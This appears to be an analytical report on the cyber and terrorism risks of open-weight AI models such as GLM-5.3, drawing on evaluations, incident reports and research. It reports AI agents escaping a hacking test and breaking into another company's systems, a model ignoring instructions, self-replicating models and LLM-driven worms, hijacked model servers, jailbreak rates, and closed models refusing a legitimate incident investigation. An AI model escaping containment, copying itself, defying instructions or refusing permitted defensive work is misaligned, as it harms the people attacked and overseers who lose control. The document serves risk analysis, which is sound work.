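### Two ways to release a dangerous model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that the company withheld the model from commercial release. Anthropic instead gave trusted defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic researchers report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws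 in critical software.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. The journalists Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai published the weights at the end of August.

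Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But it acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Hugging Face later removed one altered version, but the original model stayed in circulation.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and rewarded it for finding flaws in practice environments. The model got better at finding flaws, but it also became more than twice as good at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended. Since the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, another well-funded developer could have tried the same thing, though it would have had to build its own practice environments.

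Z.ai presented the release as helpful to defenders. It published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and offered to scan other projects' code.

### How far open models trail at hacking

Evaluators usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by giving both the same tasks, finding an older closed model that did about as well as the open one, and counting the months between their releases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison for hacking in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released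 between January and September 2025.

Part of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. They range from tasks suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to tasks that require ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

The institute also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even when it came out. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. The simulations also have no active defenders and no penalty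 for setting off an alarm, so the results are weak evidence of how any of these models would do against a well-guarded company.

The open models were much cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model achieved less, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Such low prices suit an attacker who can tolerate many failed attempts.

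The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, did its own tests. Its July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight models*).

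| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Gap in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 (internal) | Models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, short tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
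| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's figure does not show that the gap widened after July, because Epoch AI used its own index, which may weigh skills differently. The disagreement still matters because Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview four months before GLM-5.3 came out, and the best closed models were a good deal weaker two or three months earlier than that. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general AI ability has averaged four months since January 2026, so by its measures open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability.

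All these figures compare the models' capabilities without accounting for what an attacker can access. For its capability tests, CAISI had the closed models' outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, and Mythos Preview was never on general sale. A closed model may refuse a criminal's requests, and its provider may report them or close their account. A criminal could therefore reasonably prefer GLM-5.3 even if the closed model is more capable, and the gap in the capability they can use may already be zero.

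### Tests of GLM-5.3

Several organisations have used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, then has to build the most powerful exploit it can, with a score based on how much control the exploit gains. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a test by Japan's AI Safety Institute and gives CAISI's result for comparison.

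| ExploitBench score (per cent of maximum) | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24 | 54 | Mythos 5: 78; GPT-5.6 Sol: 77 |
| CAISI | 21 | 61 (best of three tries) | Mythos Preview: 57; Opus 4.8: 38 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21 | 52 | Opus 4.8: 33 |

CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is higher partly because CAISI counted the best of three tries, so it does not establish that the model beats Mythos Preview. But everyone who tested both GLM models found that the score had more than doubled in two months. Z.ai's own figures also put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model, and a company has little reason to invent results that make its own model look worse. eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour test of writing exploits, while Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai claimed a lead only at finding known flaws, where GLM-5.3 scored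 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent.

The Japanese institute nearly reported the opposite. On 2 October it had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. When it first tested GLM-5.3, the model scored less than 4 per cent, far below GLM-5.2. Staff found from the records that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and on the second run it scored 52 per cent. That run cost about $680 and took 74 hours. A low score from a single evaluator is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless, especially when the model's users can adjust the same settings as often as they like.

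In the corrected run, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control on eight of the 41 flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. On seven of the eight, its exploit could run any code the attacker chose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not manage this on any of the 41, though it was about as capable as GLM-5.3 overall. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. The American and British institutes had jointly tested Kimi K3 a month or so before GLM-5.3 came out. General ability turned out to be a poor guide to how well the next open model would write exploits. Some people had taken the Kimi K3 result as a sign that the alarm about open models was exaggerated, which was a fair reading of that model but did not hold for GLM-5.3.

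ExploitBench has limits too. It runs V8 by itself, without the other protections of a real browser, which may stop an exploit that takes over V8 from going any further. The flaws are also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even exploits for them. The Japanese institute therefore did not claim that GLM-5.3 could find new flaws or break into an actual browser.

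In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview in 56. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the rates as 12 and 14 per cent. The difference of six attempts could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous, but it has no obvious interest in announcing that a cheaper rival nearly equals the model it had thought too powerful to sell. Its account of GLM-5.3's safeguards suits its interests better, though others' experience broadly supports it. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude.

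The security research company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out entire attacks. It built 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once. Counting a single success is a generous standard, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3's result was Irregular's best so far for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

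Irregular also hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model's memory of the program's code had helped it. A model that remembers the original version can spot what the testers changed. Memory would help much less with real flaws, which have usually been in the code all along, so tests of this kind probably overstate how good a model is at finding them. Closed models also use memory in this way. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even after Irregular told it not to.

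### The patch gap

Developers of open-source software often publish the fix for a flaw before they send the update to users. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone who reads the fix can learn about a flaw that is still present on users' computers. Attackers have long known this, but turning a fix into an exploit took so much skill and time that few could finish before the update arrived.

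*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI ran on GLM-5.3 in the autumn of 2026. The model had to write exploits for Mozilla's Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time producing a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could have used this to steal saved passwords. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

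Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost more than $100,000, because the team also had to build a realistic offline environment and run preliminary tests. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore need much more than $1,000, but after doing the preparation could attack each new version cheaply. The team ran all the experiments on GLM-5.3 as a paid service, and none of the providers, including Z.ai, refused or intervened.

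The same team spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, without success. This is some evidence that well-built defences still work, but Ament and colleagues warn against relying on it, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November. The Firefox result may also be hard to repeat, because the attacks on the latest versions depended on a second flaw that nobody had made public. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

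Mozilla and Google now release browser updates weekly. If a fix is public for a week before users get it, and an attacker needs two days to build the exploit, the attacker has five days to use it. The researchers suggest that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and get them to users faster. Secrecy is awkward for open-source projects, which do most of their work in public. It may not be enough for other software either, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can find the flaw from a finished Windows update, without published source code. Nobody at Epoch AI had tried this with an open-weight model.

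Many people are slow to install updates, so flaws remain useful to attackers long after the patch gap closes. The hackers behind exploit_agent were apparently counting on this.

### April's warnings and Black October

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic and others predicted what would happen if criminals got a similar model. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that "it would be an actual disaster", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos. Chmura forecast more specifically that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, raising the risk of large disruptions and data breaches.

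The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, saw GLM-5.3 as a test of these warnings. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but that they would have continued an existing trend rather than posed a new kind of danger.

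It was too early to say, because hacking campaigns often become public months after they begin. For example, the spies who used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek were already at work in August, but Unit 42 did not publish its account of them until November. Their campaign was not a disaster and is not known to have involved GLM-5.3.

Lambert's claim about April is also difficult to test with events in September. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found thousands of flaws. If the autumn was calmer than people had feared, one reason could be that the delay gave defenders time to prepare.

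In late October, security staff faced so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began speaking of "Black October". The disclosures included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

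The next day Lambert partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by what he said but is nervous about it. He expects an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software, and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for that. He also gives more credit to those who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. But he points out that the trouble had so far been confined to companies running large digital products, and that public infrastructure had not gone down. He gives the Binance case little weight because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before language models could help them.

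Lambert does not trace any of the Black October incidents to an AI model, open-weight or closed. The timing fits GLM-5.3, which had been available for about eight weeks, but it fits several closed models too, and people still find flaws without AI. It is also easy to misattribute an attack to an open-weight model. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but an open-source agent program can send all its requests to a closed model.

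A disclosure usually means that someone found a flaw and told the maker, not that an attack took place. One would expect a surge in disclosures if thousands of defenders had just received much better tools, and Glasswing's participants and Z.ai alone had reported more than 12,000 flaws between them. But each repair also gives attackers something to work from, so defenders who find flaws quickly can increase the danger to people who are slow to install updates.

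Of the April predictions, Chmura's has held up best, at least in its direction. Criminals and spies targeted unpatched flaws on a large scale that autumn, partly with open models. Wiblin's "disaster" had not happened by the end of October. Open models had not crippled the internet's infrastructure either, as Lambert says people warning about them predicted, though few of those he quotes had put it so strongly or given a date.

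### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Security researchers were worried about open models before GLM-5.3. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported their concern that GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much to run as the leading closed models, would make attacks cheaper and easier to automate. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe describes how criminals could manage teams of AI agents that break into a network and spread through it with only occasional human attention. No company would be monitoring the agents if the criminals ran the model privately.

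Saxe has nevertheless argued elsewhere that wide access to strong models favours defenders. The two positions are compatible, because a technology can help attackers a lot and still help defenders more. A defender can scan a program once, fix the flaws the model finds and protect everyone who uses the program. Anthropic controlled admission to Glasswing, and it presumably could not vet every volunteer who maintains small but widely used software. Those volunteers can use GLM-5.3 without asking for permission.

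Closed models can also refuse to help defenders respond to an attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the leading American models declined to help because their safeguards treated the work as suspicious. The company used GLM-5.2 instead. This is probably the best argument for capable open models in security, since an attacker's own model won't refuse to help during an attack.

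Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, argued the opposite three days after Z.ai's announcement, warning that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and its own agents had just broken into another company, but he may still be right about the next few years. Defenders have to find a flaw, repair it, ship the update and persuade people to install it, while an attacker with a working exploit can use it the same day. AI has made finding flaws very fast but has done much less to get updates installed.

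The answer therefore seems to depend on the defender. Mozilla quickly repaired a dangerous flaw after receiving a report of it, and Google's browser withstood $100,000 worth of attacks. Companies like these can run the best models on their own code and update their users' software within days. Many of the organisations that attackers breached with the help of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek had much more basic weaknesses. An open model that finds such weaknesses cheaply could help these organisations too, but only if somebody there has the time to use it. Wide access will probably bring a school or a small charity more attacks and no better defence, at least until its suppliers start finding and fixing these weaknesses for it.

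Lawfare has concluded that governments cannot keep such models from bad actors. It wants them to prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, and to put more effort into securing government and business than into guardrails and export bans. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary desktop computer. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that fit on consumer hardware had tended to match the best closed models within about a year. That estimate was for general ability, not hacking.

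The advice is sound for GLM-5.3, because nobody can undo its release. It is a less convincing reason to stop caring about when the next model comes out, since even a temporary delay can be very valuable. Five months of restricted access to Mythos Preview gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 flaws, and on an updated computer, GLM-5.3 cannot exploit any that they fixed in that time.

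## Models run on hijacked or pooled computers

An open-weight model is free to download, but running it still takes hardware. GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary desktop, so a criminal who wants to use it without a company watching must buy or rent suitable computers, or use someone else's without permission.

### How much hardware a model needs

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. Developers commonly use two bytes per parameter. Users can round the parameters off so that each takes one byte or half a byte, which usually makes the model slightly worse. At half a byte each, 8 billion parameters take up 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB).

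| Model | Parameters | 2 bytes each | 1 byte each | Half a byte each | Who can afford to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | Anyone with a gaming computer |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 643 GB | 321 GB | 161 GB | A small business or a rich enthusiast |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,507 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB | A company or a well-funded gang |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | A large company or a state |

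The parameter counts come from noze's *GLM-5.3* and from Moonshot's description of its own model, *Kimi K3*. The actual files can be a little larger than the estimates. For example, the compressed copy of GLM-5.3 described in *GLM 5.3 W4A8* is about 400 GB. The computer also needs memory for the text the model is processing.

The large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part. A user can keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory, but the model then runs far more slowly. That might be fast enough to write a few phishing emails, but not to run an agent that sends thousands of requests during a break-in.

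Renting is cheaper than buying for short jobs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each. At that rate, a server with eight H100s, enough for the compressed GLM-5.3, would cost about $480 to $770 a day. The hypothetical gang in Zhang's taxonomy, which has $50,000 to spend, could rent one for two or three months. Moonshot recommends 64 or more such chips for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. Sixty-four H100s would cost roughly $4,000 to $6,000 a day.

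Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle for a lone novice who wants to run the best open models, but only a modest one for an organised group. The group may worry more about the rental company, which has its payment details and can switch off the machine. Hijacking somebody else's computer avoids both paying for hardware and dealing with a rental company.

### An attack agent that used other people's models

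In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec captured an attack agent's instructions using a decoy server that posed as an unprotected AI service. The attackers sent the server the full instructions because they expected a real model to carry them out. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the agent was supposed to scan for new targets, break in through common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

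The instructions listed about 74 tools. The hijacked model was supposed to plan the attack and choose the tools, while the attackers' own software did the scanning and breaking in. The model's owner would therefore have paid for the planning of attacks on other people.

The decoy ran none of the tools, so the capture shows what the attackers wanted but not whether their agent worked. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Symantec found no new techniques in the capture. The researchers were more concerned that a single agent combined so many known techniques, since an attacker now needs less skill to run a broad campaign.

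The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, including this agent's, from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for model servers, trying stolen API keys or searching for exposed configuration files.

A hijacker has no account with an AI company, so no company has their name or can ban them. But whoever controls the server can read everything the hijacker sends, which is how Symantec got the full instructions. Decoys can therefore reveal misuse of open-weight models that no AI company would see.

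Other security companies have caught attackers doing the same thing. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who connected hacking tools or similar software to the company's decoys between March and May 2026. Sysdig saw an attacker run an automated hacking tool on an exposed model on 12 June. The threat is clearly already here, but a handful of sightings cannot show how common it is, and many people who hijack a model server may just want a free chatbot.

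### Model servers that anyone can reach

Ollama is a popular free program for running open-weight models. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 openly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30 per cent were in China.

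These servers were not all online at once. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 21,100 on a single day, apparently in September 2025. This single-day count is a better guide than the total to how many an attacker could use at any one time.

Hardly any of these servers are likely to be able to run GLM-5.3. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and most models were compressed to about half a byte per parameter. A compressed model of that size needs 4 to 7 GB of memory. It can write spam or rewrite news articles, as CopyCop's small Llama models apparently did, but it would struggle with a difficult break-in. About 5,000 of the servers would be more useful to an attacker, because they had more capable set-ups and were online 87 per cent of the time.

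Nearly half of the servers ran models advertised as able to use tools, such as running code or contacting other systems. An intruder might therefore be able to reach the owner's files through the model, as well as use the owner's electricity. SentinelLABS considers this the most severe risk. It also found at least 201 servers where the model had standard instructions to ignore its safeguards. The researchers counted open servers, which attackers could use, but did not measure how much attackers have used them.

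### Stolen access to closed models

Attackers who look for open-weight models on exposed servers also find closed ones, because many companies route employees' requests through a gateway connected to a paid account with an AI provider. Symantec's agent looked for both these gateways and self-hosted models. Most AI tools accept requests in the same format, so a single scanner can find both, and an attacker may not care which kind of model it finds.

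Security companies call this sort of theft "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) involved. Some thieves resell what they steal. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a criminal operation that sold access to AI systems through its own marketplace. A decoy run by their company recorded 35,000 attack sessions from several groups in 40 days.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such thefts have left victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) summarises the group's findings on "LLM mixers", underground services that pool stolen keys and sell access. One offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google linked the service to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under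 eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

These prices weaken the case that criminals need open-weight models. Sixty dollars buys a month of stolen access to a closed model, or two to three hours on a rented server that can run GLM-5.3. The stolen account is a much better deal for work that the closed model does not refuse, such as translating a scammer's messages.

### Who can stop a hijacker

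| Where the model runs | Who could notice the misuse | Who could stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, attacker's own account | The provider | The provider | The attacker opens another account |
| Closed model, stolen key | The provider, or the victim from the bill | Either of them | The account belongs to a real customer |
| Open-weight model, exposed server | The server's owner | The owner, sometimes the hosting company | The owner does not know the server is open |
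| Open-weight model, rented GPUs | The rental company, usually after a complaint | The rental company | It rarely sees what the model is doing |
| Open-weight model, attacker's own GPUs | Nobody directly | Police who find the machine | They must first identify the attacker |

A thief with a stolen key to a closed model gets past identity checks, because the real customer has already passed them, but most of the model's other controls still apply. The provider can still monitor the requests and cancel the key, and a victim who sees a bill for $1 million will presumably contact the provider.

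An exposed server running an open-weight model has only its owner to protect it, and the owner may have installed Ollama at home and forgotten about it. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of between 16 and 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method. A cloud company can shut down a machine in its own data centre, but nobody can do that to a computer in someone's house. If an owner closes one server, the attacker can scan for another.

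Ollama's developers could probably do more to prevent hijacking than any individual owner. If the program required a password whenever someone opened it to the internet, most new servers would be safe from casual hijackers. Owners of old versions would still have to install the update.

### Pooling computers by agreement

Some networks pool computers with their owners' consent. Petals, which researchers released in 2022, lets people run a model that is too large for any one of their computers. Each participant's computer holds a few of the model's layers, and a request passes from computer to computer until it has gone through all the layers. In early tests, Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second.

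This is decentralised AI in the stronger sense, but it is not very attractive to criminals. The network is slow, and requests pass through strangers' computers, so a participant may be able to learn what others are asking. A stolen key gives an attacker a better and faster model. None of the hacking operations described above is known to have used such a network.

Other networks train new models. Training is much harder over the internet than in a data centre, because GPUs usually exchange enormous amounts of data as they train. Newer methods let each group of GPUs work alone for a while and then share a compressed summary of its changes to the model. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on about 1 trillion tokens, using GPUs on three continents. In March 2026 a project called Templar presented what it described as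 the largest training run of this kind so far. The resulting model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

| Model | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion | about 5 × 10²³ |
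| Grok 4 (closed, 2025) | Epoch AI's estimate | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Training Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computation as training INTELLECT-1, but only about a thousandth as much as training Grok 4, which came out eight months earlier. Participants also needed data-centre GPUs, so ordinary laptops would not have been enough.

Decentralised training is unlikely to produce dangerous models soon, mainly because malicious users don't need it. They can download GLM-5.3, which is far more capable than anything these networks have produced. Decentralised training would matter more if the large developers stopped publishing their best weights, because it could supply new open models that a government couldn't limit by dealing with a few companies. But the networks would first have to become much larger, and a project that needs thousands of expensive GPUs would be hard to hide.

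### Programs that spread and bring a model with them

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, so installing the right update stopped it. A worm that contained a language model could look for a different way into each computer.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built such a program and released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. It used an unaltered open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained administrator-level control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to about 20 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. It also read published descriptions of flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended, and exploited those flaws in 41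 of 67 attempts on the three machines that had them.

Copies of the worm on machines without a GPU send their questions to a model running elsewhere, so the worm can spread to cheap devices. In the main experiments, all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The main experiments show that the worm can spread, but they may exaggerate how fast it would spread without the researchers' GPUs.

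The network was also an easy target because the researchers had planted at least one flaw on every machine. They deliberately left out features for hiding the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary defences, such as dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords and installing updates, would still block the worm's routes.

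In a Palisade Research paper, Air and colleagues tested whether a model could break into a server and install a complete copy of itself there. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that needs only one data-centre GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 attempts in which it did not refuse. The closed model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, but it installed a copy of a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself without human help from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to one in Finland and then to one in India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

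The researchers had chosen these servers, given each a simple flaw and a suitable GPU, and told the model where to find the next one. A real worm would have to find such machines itself, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck, because few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. Copying a model also leaves traces that defenders can look for. The largest Qwen model in the study takes up about 119 GB, and an unexpected transfer of that size would stand out on most company networks, though less so at a company that works with AI.

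Worms of this kind are closer to happening than dangerous models trained by volunteers, since all the parts work in a laboratory and the models are free. Unlike stolen access, though, they are not yet an established threat. The agent Symantec reported came fairly close, because its operators told it to keep infecting new machines without supervision. But it depended on finding models that other people were already running, and there is no published evidence that it installed its own.

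## Terrorists and violent extremists

Most terrorist plots have small budgets, so few plotters would rent a server that can run GLM-5.3. They may not need one, because answering questions about targets, weapons and avoiding the police is usually much easier than breaking into a company's network. A small open-weight model or an ordinary chatbot can answer many of these questions, though whether it does depends mostly on its safeguards.

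### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the first terrorism-specific test of AI models. The organisation, a London non-profit that helps technology companies deal with terrorist material, listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them in a pilot. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. Two of the open-weight models were stripped copies that outsiders had made and posted for anyone to download.

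The testers asked single questions in English, with no follow-up and no tricks to get past a refusal. Some versions of the questions stated an intention to cause harm, some gave no harmful purpose, and some claimed to come from a researcher.

The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all answers gave what the organisation calls "usable uplift", meaning more help than a web search would provide. For comparison, it had software run the searches a competent person might try and collect the results.

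The two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, which slightly lowers the overall refusal rate. Assuming every model was asked the same number of questions, the other 25 refused about 61 per cent of them.

Changing a request's stated purpose from harm to research, while keeping its technical content the same, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. This is hard for a developer to fix, because real researchers and police officers also ask such questions, and a model has no means of identifying the user. The provider of a closed model can at least reserve some answers for customers whose identity it has checked.

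Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives or getting firearms. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and hire people who know about terrorism.

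### Why open and closed models scored alike

Anthropic's closed model Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. China's MiniMax came close behind, while two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest, along with the copies stripped of their safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones.

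This is not very surprising, because developers train open-weight and closed models to refuse in much the same way, though some put more effort into it than others. A test of single questions measures the results of that training, which is the main safeguard that remains when a developer publishes the weights. It doesn't measure monitoring or account bans, which are lost at that point. The pilot shows that an unmodified open-weight model can refuse as reliably as a closed one, but not that the two are equally safe when terrorists use them, since anyone with modest skill can remove the open model's refusals.

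The comparison also covers only four closed models, with about 90 answers per model, so small differences in rank could easily be chance. Tech Against Terrorism both wrote the questions and graded the answers. Its executive director, Adam Hadley, campaigns for this kind of testing, and the organisation offers to help developers do it. Even an answer graded as useful might not have enabled a real person to carry out an attack, because the graders judged only the text. But a user who rephrased a question after a refusal would probably get more out of these models than the testers did.

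Two other tests suggest that closed chatbots also have serious weaknesses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes one from late 2025, in which researchers posed as people planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. The chatbots gave practical help about 75 per cent of the time and discouraged violence in only 12 per cent of cases. Claude discouraged it in 76 per cent of cases, but Perplexity, a commercial search chatbot, helped every time. Perplexity's rate matches that of the worse of the two stripped models in the benchmark, though the questions were different.

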